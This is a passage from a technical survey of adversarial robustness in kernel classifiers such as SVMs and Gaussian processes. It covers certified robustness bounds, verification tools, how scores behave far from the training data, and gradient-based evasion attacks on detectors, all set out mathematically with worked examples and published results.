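As the change to an input gets smaller, the bound shrinks faster for a Gaussian kernel than for a Laplacian one. After a small change of size ε, the Gaussian similarity is about 1 − γε², so the bound is about √(2γ) · ε‖f‖, which is proportional to the change. The Laplacian similarity is about 1 − γε, so the bound is about √(2γε) · ‖f‖, which grows as the square root of the change. Making the change four times smaller therefore only halves the Laplacian bound. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.014‖f‖ for the Gaussian and 0.141‖f‖ for the Laplacian.

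A trained Laplacian classifier has a fixed set of support vectors, so its score changes by at most γε Σ|αᵢ|, which is proportional to ε rather than √ε. The norm-based bound contains a square root because it has to hold for every function with the same norm, including those with large coefficients of opposite sign on two nearly identical examples. An SVM's cap on |αᵢ| rules out the most extreme of these.

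The bound is exact for a function with equal and opposite coefficients at x and x′, as in the running example. For the move from 0 to 2, it gives 1.315 × 1.315 = 1.729, which is the true fall. For shorter moves the bound greatly overestimates the fall, so at b = −0.2 it certifies a radius of only 0.137, less than a fifth of the true 0.731.

This bound is easy to compute because the defender calculates ‖f‖ only once, and then the score alone determines each input's certified radius. SVM training already keeps ‖f‖ down, but a classifier that needs many support vectors may still have a large norm. If an input scores 1 and ‖f‖ is 20, the certificate covers only inputs whose similarity to the original is above 0.99875. With γ = 1, this means a radius of 0.035 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.00125 for the Laplacian.

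### Feature space and input space

The quantity √(2 − 2k(x, x′)) is the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′), the images of the two inputs in feature space. The function-norm bound and the kernel version of Xu and colleagues' theorem therefore both model an attack as a move in feature space, although a real attacker can only change the input.

Most points in a ball around Φ(x) are not the image of any input. Under a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, every image has length 1, so all images lie on the surface of a sphere, and they cover only a thin, curved part of it. An adversary who could move freely in feature space would leave the sphere and take the shortest path to the boundary. In the running example with b = −0.2, that path has length 0.505, while the nearest actual input on the boundary has an image 1.019 away. A guarantee against every shift in the ball is valid for real attacks, but it is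 conservative because it also covers shifts that no input can produce.

Equal steps in input space also become unequal steps in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, changing an input x by 0.1 moves its image by 0.141, while the images of all inputs further than 3 from x lie between 1.4141 and 1.4142 from the image of x. A feature-space ball of radius √2 around that image contains the image of every possible input, so no finite input budget matches it. For the polynomial kernel (x·z)² with a single feature, the size of the step also depends on the starting point. Going from 1 to 1.1 moves the image by 0.21, and going from 10 to 10.1 moves it by 2.01. The input-space and feature-space balls coincide only for the linear kernel with a budget in the ℓ2 norm.

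Russu points out that changing a single feature of x tends to alter its similarity to almost every training example. If γ is small enough, a sparse attack on the input becomes a dense one in feature space. Matching the penalty to the attacker's norm, which works well for linear classifiers, therefore has no simple counterpart for kernel classifiers.

### The steepest slope nearby

A bound can stay in input space and still use information about the whole function. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, start from the fact that the score cannot change by more than the length of the path times the steepest slope along it. For an input with a positive score in a two-class problem, their certified radius becomes

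max over R > 0 of min{ g(x) / S(R), R },

where S(R) is the largest dual norm of the gradient ∇g anywhere within distance R of x. A larger R takes in more territory and may meet a steeper slope, while a smaller R caps the certificate at R, so the best value lies in between. With more than two classes, the difference between the predicted class's score and each rival's score takes the place of g, and the closest rival sets the radius. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, and the formula then gives the exact distance to the boundary.

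Locality matters because, as Hein and Andriushchenko argue, an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. A bound on the slope over the whole input space reflects only the sharp changes. On neural networks with one hidden layer, their local bounds gave certified radii up to eight times as large as a global bound did.

The table compares the methods on the running example, at x = 0 with b = −0.2, and adds the same classifier with a Gaussian kernel. (The Laplacian score has a corner at each support vector, where the theorem does not strictly apply, but the same argument works with the steepest slope on either side.)

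| Method | Laplacian | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 0.137 | 0.411 |
| Steepest slope nearby | 0.585 | 0.622 |
| Each support vector separately | 0.731 | 0.863 |
| True distance | 0.731 | 0.863 |
| 2016 formula (invalid) | 1.464 | 1.261 |

The termwise bound is not always tighter than the slope bound. At the input midway between two malicious support vectors, the vectors' contributions to the gradient partly cancel. Within a budget of 0.5, the slope bound allows the score to fall by up to 0.231 and the termwise bound by up to 0.525, although the score cannot actually fall at all.

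S(R) is hard to compute because the squared gradient of a kernel machine is a double sum over pairs of training examples. For the Gaussian kernel and the ℓ2 norm, Hein and Andriushchenko work out the largest and smallest contribution each pair can make within the ball, and use whichever is worse given the signs of the coefficients. Because each pair gets its own worst case, the result is loose in the same way as the termwise bound, and they call it "not very tight". The computation is also slow, since the 60,000 training images of MNIST make 3.6 billion pairs, and they could compute certificates only for the best parameter settings.

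They also turned the theorem into a training penalty, the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser:

Ω = (1/(nK²)) Σᵢ Σₗ,ₘ ‖∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇fₘ(xᵢ)‖₂²,

where n is the number of training examples, K the number of classes and fₗ the score of class l. With two classes this is, up to a constant, the average squared slope of g at the training examples. The usual penalty on the function norm also discourages curvature and other higher derivatives, which Hein and Andriushchenko consider irrelevant to robustness. For a kernel machine the new penalty keeps the training problem convex, so training still finds the global optimum. It controls the slope only at the training examples themselves, however, and the theorem needs it controlled in a whole ball around each test input.

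They trained Gaussian-kernel classifiers on all ten MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each test image, they computed a certified radius and ran an attack that searched for a small ℓ2 change that would cause an error.

| Penalty in training | Test error | Average change found by the attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Function norm | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
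| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The attack had to change images 63% more when the classifier was trained with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty instead of the function norm, with no loss of accuracy. The classifier trained with the function norm labeled one handwritten 1 as a 7 after a change of 1.2. It took a change of 3.5 to fool the one trained with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, and the altered image looked like something between a 1 and an 8.

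The certified radii rank the two classifiers in the opposite order to the attack. The true distance lies between the certified radius and the attack's result, which differ by a factor of 33 for the function norm and 69 for the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. A radius of 0.058, spread evenly over 784 pixels, is about half a grey level per pixel. The certificates are therefore too weak to settle which penalty is better. The attack's results are better for the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, but they are only upper limits on the true distance.

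### Verifying support vector machines

A verifier can get tighter bounds from the same idea by tracking what the support vectors have in common. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. Its tool, SAVer, runs the classifier on a whole set of inputs at once, replacing each arithmetic operation with one on sets whose result is guaranteed to contain every possible outcome. If the final set of scores lies entirely on one side of zero, no input in the starting set can change the class. If it straddles zero, the result is inconclusive, because there may be an evading input or the sets may just have grown too large during the computation.

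The simplest sets are intervals. For an ℓ∞ budget δ, each pixel becomes the interval from its value minus δ to its value plus δ, cut off at 0 and 1. The tool computes an interval for each kernel value and sums these intervals, weighted by their coefficients. This is a termwise bound for a box-shaped budget, and it has the same weakness because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. For x between −c and c, for example, it gives x − x the range −2c to 2c instead of 0. Every pixel occurs once for each support vector in a kernel score, so the computed interval can be wider than the score's true range.

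To reduce this loss, SAVer also represents each quantity as

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + aᵣεᵣ,

where each ε is an unknown between −1 and 1. The unknown εⱼ stands for the change to pixel j and is the same in every kernel value, so opposite effects of one pixel cancel when the tool adds the terms. The last term collects all the errors from multiplications and exponentials. In a small example of theirs, with a quadratic kernel and four support vectors, intervals put the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which proves nothing. The second representation puts it between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the input is safe. Neither method is always tighter, so SAVer computes both ranges and keeps the overlap.

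For a linear classifier with two classes, intervals give the exact answer. With ten digits, some precision is lost in any case. SVM software commonly trains one classifier for each pair of classes, 45 for ten digits, and predicts the class with the most votes. Suppose class 5 gets two votes at one input in the set and two different votes at another, while class 1 wins with three votes at both. An analysis that treats each pair separately shows that class 5 can get any of these four votes, but cannot rule out that it gets all four at the same input, so it fails to certify a set on which the prediction never changes.

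Ranzato and Zanella compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, on the first 100 MNIST test images. The table gives the share of correctly classified images with a proof that no change within the budget alters the class.

| Largest change per pixel | SVM, Gaussian kernel | SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 9 | Network with adversarial training | Network with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
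| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has already altered. The largest budget here is about eight grey levels per pixel. The results for the Gaussian kernel are impressive because they are proven to hold against any attack. They are weaker evidence for a comparison with neural networks, because a low certified share can come from a fragile network or from a verifier that too often fails to find a proof, and the table doesn't show which. The sample is also small, and Ranzato and Zanella read the network figures off published charts.

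The results fit Hein and Andriushchenko's suspicion that their bound was loose and their classifiers were more robust than it suggested. A change of 0.03 in every pixel has an ℓ2 size of 0.84, about fourteen times their average certified radius for the function norm. This is not a direct test, because the two budgets have different shapes and the classifiers differ.

SAVer took at most half a second per image. On the full test set, the Gaussian kernel had the highest certified share. The certified share fell when the SVM trained on more images, which Ranzato and Zanella attributed to overfitting. Another possible reason is that more training images usually mean more support vectors, and each one adds approximation error to the final range. The share could therefore fall even if the true distances stayed the same.

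*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) bounds the minimum using Lagrangian duality, which replaces the attacker's minimisation with a related maximisation problem. Any feasible value of the dual problem is at most the true minimum, so a positive value certifies robustness.

### Gaussian process classifiers

A Gaussian process classifier is a Bayesian relative of the SVM. It gives each input a probability distribution over scores, with a mean of the form Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). With two classes and the usual symmetric conversion from scores to probabilities, the sign of the mean decides the class regardless of the variance, so a valid lower bound on a kernel score certifies these decisions too. The variance affects the classifier's confidence and, with three or more classes, its decision.

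In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) bound both the mean and the variance over a box of inputs. For the mean, they enclose each kernel value between two straight-line functions of a simpler quantity, such as the squared distance s for the Gaussian kernel. Because exp(−γs) is convex in s, a tangent lies below it and a chord above it. To bound the mean from below, they use the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The weighted sum of these lines is quadratic in the input, and its minimum over the box is easy to find one feature at a time.

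This gives a much tighter bound for the input between malicious support vectors at −1 and 1. One squared distance grows as the other shrinks, so after a move of δ they add up to 2 + 2δ². For a budget of 0.5, the tangents at s = 1 give a lower bound of 0.552, compared with 0.211 from the termwise bound. The true minimum is 0.736.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap. The algorithm splits the box into smaller boxes, computes a lower bound on the score in each, and evaluates the score at some point inside to get an upper bound on the minimum. It keeps splitting until the two bounds agree to within a chosen tolerance, which Patanè and colleagues prove takes finitely many steps. Stopping early still gives a valid but looser certificate. The method covers the Gaussian, Matérn, rational quadratic and periodic kernels.

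A finite number of steps can still be far too many to compute, since splitting each of 784 pixels just once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The MNIST experiments were therefore limited to feature-based analyses of subsets with two or three classes. Across four data sets, classifiers that used expectation propagation to approximate the score distribution were more robust than those that used the Laplace approximation, which is unrelated to the Laplacian kernel.

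Patanè and colleagues also found that robustness generally rose with the number of training examples in sparse Gaussian processes. These models replace the training data with a fixed number of representative points, so the number of kernel terms doesn't grow with the data. Ranzato and Zanella saw the opposite trend in SVMs. The contrast is consistent with the verifier, and not only the classifier, getting worse as the SVMs grew.

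All of these certificates apply to one known input at a time. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) instead bound how far the score can move when an attacker changes a few features of any input in a bounded domain, including unseen inputs. The attacker may change only a limited number of features but can set each to any value in its range. To compute the bound, they cut the domain into slices, bound the largest rise in the score along each feature, and add up the largest of these bounds.

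No such guarantee could rule out every change of class, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary. Smith and colleagues therefore consider only confident errors, in which the attacker moves an input from the lowest 5% of training scores to the highest 5%, or the reverse. In a test with three features, these thresholds were 3.97 apart and changing two features could provably move the score by at most 3.94, so a confident error required changing all three. A million trial changes to two features moved the score by at most 3.49, which suggests the bound was fairly tight.

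On small 8 × 8 images of 3s and 5s, with 100 training examples, an attacker had to change at least three pixels to cause a confident error. For logistic regression, a linear method, the guaranteed minimum was two pixels, and accuracy was about 70%, compared with more than 80% for the kernel method. The bound gets looser with more training examples, so for full-size images of 0s and 1s, the researchers compressed 1,000 training examples into four representative points. In some configurations, this raised the guarantee to dozens of pixels. A spammer or malware author who only needs to barely cross the threshold may still succeed with fewer changes.

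## What the score becomes far from the training data

An attacker with a large budget can move an input away from the training data altogether, and the score there depends on how the kernel behaves at long range. With a linear kernel, the score keeps changing at the same rate. A polynomial score changes faster still. Let x = tu, the point at distance t from the origin in the direction u. The kernel (x·xᵢ + c)^p then becomes (t u·xᵢ + c)^p, and for large t the score is close to

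t^p Σᵢ αᵢ (u·xᵢ)^p.

Unless this sum is zero, the score grows or falls without limit, and its sign depends only on the direction. Opposite directions get the same label if p is even and opposite labels if p is odd. With the running example's coefficients, +1 at 0 and −1 at 2, the kernel (xz + 1)² gives the score b − 4x² − 4x, so remote inputs on both sides count as legitimate, whatever b is. With the kernel (xz + 1)³, remote inputs on the left count as malicious and those on the right as legitimate.

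### The limit value

With a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, every similarity goes to zero as the input moves away from the support vectors. Only the bias remains, so the score has a limit value, b. To see how fast it gets there, let D be the distance from x to the nearest support vector. No similarity can exceed κ(D), and therefore

|g(x) − b| ≤ κ(D) · Σᵢ |αᵢ|.

Once the right-hand side is smaller than |b|, the score must have the same sign as b. For the Laplacian kernel this happens when D exceeds (1/γ) ln(Σ|αᵢ|/|b|), and for the Gaussian kernel when D² exceeds the same quantity. Because of the logarithm, the size of the coefficients has little effect on the threshold distance. With γ = 1, Σ|αᵢ| = 1,000 and |b| = 0.1, the threshold is 9.2 for the Laplacian and 3.0 for the Gaussian. Making the coefficients a thousand times larger raises these distances only to 16.1 and 4.0.

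For an SVM, the bound can be halved. If b is negative, only malicious support vectors can lift the score above b, and their coefficients make up half of Σ|αᵢ|. In the running example with b = −0.2, the general bound guarantees a "legitimate" label beyond a distance of 2.30 from the nearest support vector, and the tighter bound guarantees it beyond 1.61. The true boundary on the left is 1.46 from the malicious support vector. This is slightly less than 1.61 because the legitimate support vector at 2 still lowers the score a little at that distance.

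### Which class gets the remote inputs

The sign of b, after any threshold adjustment, determines the label of every input far from the training data. The table shows how much this affects an attacker who starts at 0 in the running example.

| b | Malicious inputs | Evasion by moving left | Evasion by moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | between −1.464 and 0.731 | beyond 1.464 | beyond 0.731 |
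| 0 | below 1 | impossible | beyond 1 |
| +0.2 | below 1.269 or above 3.464 | impossible | between 1.269 and 3.464 |

With b = −0.2, an attacker can evade the classifier by moving left, away from all legitimate data. Russu describes this kind of evasion, in which the attacker only has to get far enough from known malicious samples, without imitating legitimate ones, and attributes it to a weakness in the learning algorithm. If an attacker can evade only by imitating legitimate data, and succeeds, the weakness is in the features, which fail to distinguish the two classes.

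Moving left never brings the score below −0.2, whereas the score at the legitimate support vector is −1.065. An attacker therefore has a reason to move toward the legitimate data only if they want a confident error, rather than just to evade the classifier.

With b = +0.2, an attacker can evade detection only by entering the interval from 1.269 to 3.464, which surrounds the legitimate support vector. But the classifier then also rejects unfamiliar legitimate inputs. A legitimate input at 4 is closer to the legitimate support vector than to the malicious one, yet it scores 0.083 and raises an alarm.

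Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, study problems where an input may belong to none of the training classes. They prove the general rule that an SVM with a Gaussian kernel gives positive scores only in a bounded region if and only if b is negative. At exactly b = 0, the score tends to zero far from the training data, so the region may or may not be bounded. The proof requires only that the kernel tend to zero with distance, so it also applies to the Laplacian kernel.

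In their setting, the positive class is the known class that the classifier should enclose. A security engineer wants to enclose the legitimate class, which has negative scores, and so needs a positive b. The widely used LibSVM library can add to the confusion because it writes the decision function as w·x − ρ, so a positive ρ is a negative b.

### What sets the bias

SVM training sets b so that every support vector below the cap lies exactly on the margin, which gives

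b = yᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

This formula does not involve remote inputs, so their label is a by-product of training. Training may even leave that label undetermined. In the running example with C = 1, both coefficients are at the cap, and every b between −0.135 and 0.135 gives the same training loss. Some of these values make the classifier label all remote inputs malicious, and others make it label them all legitimate.

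The balance of the training data has a strong influence. In 2003, Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, worked out what happens when the kernel becomes extremely narrow. Each training example then resembles only itself, so its score is αᵢ + b. If C is large enough, training brings every malicious example to a score of +1 and every legitimate one to −1. Because the coefficients must sum to zero, n₊ malicious and n₋ legitimate examples give

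b = (n₊ − n₋)/(n₊ + n₋).

The classifier assigns the minority label in small regions around the minority examples and the majority label everywhere else. With the class proportions of the Drebin data, b would be −0.91.

Keerthi and Lin show that a very small C also makes the classifier assign every possible input to the majority class, whatever the width of the kernel. The cap then forces all coefficients towards zero, but the majority examples cannot all be at the cap, because the minority has too few coefficients to balance them. Any majority example below the cap must still score at or beyond the margin on its own side, and only b is large enough to produce that score.

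Practical classifiers lie between these extremes but show the same tendency. Mendes Júnior and colleagues recorded the sign of b in SVMs trained on 22 data sets. When each SVM separated one class from all the others combined, b was negative in 98.5% of cases. When each separated just two classes, b was negative in 50.3% of cases on average, ranging from 26% to 69% across data sets.

They explain informally that b is usually negative because the other classes outnumber the positive class and tend to surround it. Position also affects the sign of b. In a two-feature example with three classes, the SVM for a class that formed a ring around the other two had a positive b. They suggest that a negative b helps explain why Gaussian-kernel SVMs do well at detecting a single class of interest. A malware detector trained on mostly legitimate files has the same imbalance, but there a negative b works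 against the defender, because the detector classifies unfamiliar files as legitimate.

Resetting b to reach a chosen false-positive rate overrides the value learned in training. For a rate of 1%, the engineer finds the value of f that 1% of legitimate validation inputs exceed, and sets b to minus that value. Remote inputs are classified as malicious only if b is positive, which requires f to be negative for at least 99% of the legitimate inputs. A rate of 0.1% raises this requirement to 99.9%, so a stricter limit on false positives makes it harder to keep remote inputs classified as malicious.

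### Kernel models without a bias

In a kernel machine without a bias, such as those of Yadav and colleagues, the score tends to zero and its sign depends on which similarities vanish last. For the Gaussian kernel and x = tu,

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γt²) · exp(2γt u·xᵢ) · exp(−γ‖xᵢ‖²).

The first factor is the same for every support vector and does not affect the sign. As t grows, the second factor makes the support vector with the largest u·xᵢ dominate the others. Far from the data, the label in each direction is therefore the sign of the coefficient of the support vector that lies furthest out in that direction. If legitimate support vectors surround the malicious ones, the classifier labels every remote input legitimate. Otherwise, both classes usually get unbounded regions.

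The Laplacian kernel with the ℓ2 norm gives a less one-sided result. Far from the training data, a weighted vote of the support vectors determines the label, with weights proportional to exp(γ u·xᵢ), which stay fixed as t grows. In the running example with b = 0, distant inputs on the left are malicious and those on the right are legitimate, as with a linear classifier, but the scores are tiny, such as 0.00004 at −10.

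At still larger distances, a computer rounds every similarity to zero. All classes then tie, and software often picks the first class in its list. A defender can avoid this by adding a fixed bias after training, as Mendes Júnior and colleagues suggest.

### How far is far?

Feature values are usually bounded, and Yadav and colleagues define their kernel machines only on a bounded domain. If images have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, no two can be more than 28 apart in the ℓ2 norm. The kernel's width determines whether any of them count as far from the training data. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 0.001, even an all-black and an all-white image have a similarity of 0.46, so the limit value may not describe the score of any possible image.

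With a narrow kernel, even ordinary test images can be far from the training data. Two versions of the same handwritten digit can easily differ by the equivalent of 50 pixels changing from black to white, which is a squared distance of 50. With γ = 0.5, their similarity is exp(−25), or about 10⁻¹¹. If all support vectors are at least this far from a test image and Σ|αᵢ| is 1,000, the image's score differs from b by less than 0.0000001.

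When the kernel is extremely narrow, the classifier gives nearly every new input the same label, even if it fits the training data perfectly. Keerthi and Lin leave out one training example at a time and classify it with an SVM trained on the rest. They find that, with such a kernel, the SVM misclassifies every example from the minority class and no others.

High dimension also gives an attacker cheap ways to add distance. Suppose that q pixels are black in the attacker's image and in every support vector, as pixels near the edge of a digit image often are. Turning them white adds q to every squared distance, so for the Gaussian kernel

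f(x′) = exp(−γq) · f(x).

With γ = 0.05 and b = −0.2, an image with f(x) = 1.2 has a score of 1.0. Whitening 36 edge pixels makes the score negative without making the image look more like a legitimate one. A linear or polynomial score would not change, because these pixels contribute nothing to x·xᵢ. With b = +0.2, the attack also fails against the Gaussian kernel, because the score falls towards 0.2 and never reaches zero.

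### Remote scores and confidence

When a score is close to b, the training data have little influence on the result, but the classifier may still report high confidence. Many systems convert scores into probabilities with a curve fitted to held-out data. A common choice, Platt scaling, sets the probability of "malicious" to 1/(1 + exp(Ag + B)), with A and B fitted. Every remote input then gets the probability 1/(1 + exp(Ab + B)), which can take any value between 0 and 1. With A = −4, B = 0 and the earlier value b = −0.91, this probability is 2.6%, so the system would classify every remote input as legitimate with 97% confidence.

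Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out a similar problem in PISVM, a method designed to reject unfamiliar inputs. PISVM fits a distribution to the lowest scores of the positive training examples and uses it to decide whether a new input belongs to the class. If b lies within the range of those scores, PISVM can accept inputs at any distance from the training data.

An input can score near zero without being far from the training data. In the running example with b = 0, the input at 1 scores exactly zero because it is equally similar to both support vectors, while the input at −10 scores almost zero because it is barely similar to either. The score alone cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, but the sum of the similarities can, since it is 0.74 at 1 and 0.00005 at −10.

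In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) illustrate the same distinction with a small neural network trained on three classes in the plane. Rejecting inputs with confidence below 0.9 removed only those on which the classes conflicted, and confidence stayed high in vast areas without data. They then replaced the last layer with one that measures the distance to each class and rejected inputs far from all of them, which also removed inputs in the empty areas. Their method measures distance in the features that the network computes, so an input far from the data can still pass if the network maps it close to a known class.

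*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an early experiment in which a radial basis function (RBF) network for MNIST digits had low confidence far from the data. The network has one Gaussian-shaped unit per class. Each unit's output is the probability of its class, and it falls to zero as the input moves away from the unit's center. The network has no bias term or further function that could turn an output near zero into a confident one.

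"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared a radial basis function (RBF) network with softmax regression, a linear method, and a maxout network, a piecewise linear neural network. The attack moved each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the loss. A separate test fed the classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5.

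| Classifier | Error under attack | Average confidence on those errors | Error on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

On unaltered test images, the RBF network's average confidence was 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that such networks are "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, meaning that their confidence is low when they misclassify one. This is much weaker than robustness, because the network still misclassified more than half of the altered images. Low confidence protects a system only if the system rejects low-confidence inputs, and it may then reject many unaltered ones too.

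The attack was also a poor test of whether confident errors exist. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves the image a distance of 7, which can easily take it so far from every unit's centre that confidence is automatically low. An attacker who wanted a confident error would move the image towards the centre of another class, and the experiment did not include such an attack. Far from the centres, gradients are close to zero, which can make the right direction hard to find. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that RBF units generalise poorly, and their attempts to train deeper RBF networks ended with high training error.

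### Neural networks far from the data

Most neural networks behave very differently far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. As the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class tends to 100%.

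The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and equals a linear function plus a constant within each one. A straight path cannot return to a convex region after leaving it. Since the number of regions is finite, a straight path outwards from the origin must eventually enter one and stay there.

From that point on the network is a linear classifier, and the gap between the highest class score and the others grows in proportion to distance. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1, so the probability of the highest-scoring class approaches 100%, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that last region. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes the effect appear farther from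 the data.

Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite for classifiers with a Gaussian kernel, K classes and no bias. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

(1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how much the coefficients of any two classes differ in total. This is the earlier bound on |g(x) − b|, carried through the softmax function. For ten classes, ε = 0.01 and A = 1,000, the required distance is 4.3 with γ = 0.5 and 21.5 with γ = 0.02. The second figure is most of the way across the box of possible digit images.

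The result also depends on the classifier having no bias terms. If one of the ten classes had a bias of 5 and the others had none, the classifier would assign every input far from the training data to that class with 94% confidence.

The theorem about ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three sets of colour photographs. When they projected the scaled images back into the permitted pixel range, at least 98.7% of them still got a confidence above 95%, so networks can also be overconfident on noise within that range.

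Training the networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence, reduced the last figure to 0% on MNIST but only to 50% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The tests did not include kernel classifiers, so the contrast with kernels rests on the two proofs.

### Random features need not fade

A kernel classifier compares each new input with every support vector, which is slow when there are many. Random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, avoid this by replacing the kernel with an average of cosines,

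s(x, z) = (2/m) Σⱼ cos(ωⱼ·(x − z)),

with m/2 random frequencies ωⱼ. Their distribution depends on the kernel and makes the expected value of s(x, z) exactly k(x, z). The decision function becomes θ·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) contains m sines and cosines of the input and θ is a vector of weights. The cost of a prediction no longer depends on the number of support vectors.

Cosines do not fade with distance. A Gaussian kernel fades because infinitely many cosines cancel one another, and a finite number of them cancel only roughly. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, give the variance of the approximate similarity as

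(1/m) · [1 + k(2Δ) − 2k(Δ)²],

where Δ = x − z and k(Δ) is the true similarity at that separation. Far away both kernel terms vanish and the variance tends to 1/m, not to zero. With 1,000 features, the approximate similarity of two remote inputs is typically about 0.03 above or below zero, even if the true similarity is 10⁻¹¹.

These errors carry over to the score. For remote inputs, θ·φ(x) fluctuates around zero with a typical size of ‖θ‖/√m, where ‖θ‖ approximates the function norm. If the norm is 20 and m is 1,000, the fluctuations are about 0.63. If a defender sets b = +0.2 to keep remote inputs on the malicious side, many will still fall on the legitimate side. Reducing the typical fluctuation to 0.2 would take 10,000 features, and keeping nearly all remote inputs on the malicious side would take several times more. Any finite sum of cosines also comes arbitrarily close to repeating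 itself, so some extremely distant inputs have almost the same features as a training example.

Guarantees on the largest error over all pairs of inputs hold only within a region of limited diameter, and the number of features they require grows with the logarithm of that diameter. For 784 pixels, a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.02 and a largest error of 0.1, Sutherland and Schneider's tighter bound requires about 7 million features for 95% certainty. Practical systems use far fewer and rely on typical errors being smaller. The bound applies only to kernels that are smooth at zero distance, so it doesn't cover the Laplacian kernel.

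Random features also affect Gaussian processes, whose variance normally returns to its prior value far from the data, indicating a lack of evidence. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives an example where fitting the data uses up the flexibility of 500 random features, so the model extrapolates arbitrarily and has too little uncertainty away from the data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes this effect, known as variance starvation, as a systematic underestimate of uncertainty.

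Yadav and colleagues found that classifiers with more random features were generally more robust to attack, except for the Laplacian kernel trained with the squared loss. Their attacks make small changes to real images, so this result concerns the quality of the approximation near the data. They don't test how the approximation behaves far from it.

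## Finding an evading input, and why a failed search proves little

A defender can also search for an evading input directly, as an attacker would. This is easy against a linear classifier, because the same change is best for every input. Against a kernel classifier, the usual method is gradient descent on the score. It often finds an evading input quickly, but it can stop at an input whose score is still positive even though evading inputs exist elsewhere within the budget.

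### The gradient of a kernel score

The gradient ∇g(x) gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. For a Gaussian kernel it is

∇g(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (xᵢ − x).

The bias is missing because a constant has no slope. An attacker moves against the gradient, so each malicious support vector pushes the input away from itself and each legitimate one pulls the input closer. At distance r, the strength of the push or pull is

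2γ |αᵢ| r exp(−γr²),

which is zero at the support vector itself, peaks at r = 1/√(2γ) and then fades quickly.

At a squared distance of 50, the earlier figure for two images of the same digit, a support vector with a coefficient of 1 contributes a term of magnitude 0.058 to the gradient of the decision function if γ = 0.05. If γ = 0.5, the magnitude is about 10⁻¹⁰, so the gradient's direction depends almost entirely on the few nearest support vectors.

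For a Laplacian kernel with the ℓ2 norm, the strength is γ|αᵢ| exp(−γr). This fades more slowly and is 0.015 in the same case with γ = 0.5. For a polynomial kernel, the gradient is p Σᵢ αᵢ (x·xᵢ + c)^(p−1) xᵢ, and it usually grows far from the data if p is 2 or more.

### Projected gradient descent

In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues described a general attack of this kind in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. It works on any classifier whose score has a gradient. Starting from the malicious input, the attacker repeats the step

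x ← P( x − t ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖ ),

where t is the step length. The projection P moves any point outside the permitted region back to its edge. For an ℓ2 budget, P shortens the change to the permitted length, and for images the attacker also cuts off pixel values below 0 or above 1. The search ends when a step lowers the score by less than a small threshold.

Features that are counts, such as keyword counts in a file, can change only by whole numbers. The attacker then changes one feature at a time, choosing the one with the largest gradient component among the possible changes that lower the score.

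Dividing by the gradient's length makes all steps equally long, so a small gradient does not slow the search. But in a nearly flat region, the score barely falls with each step, so the stopping rule ends the search.

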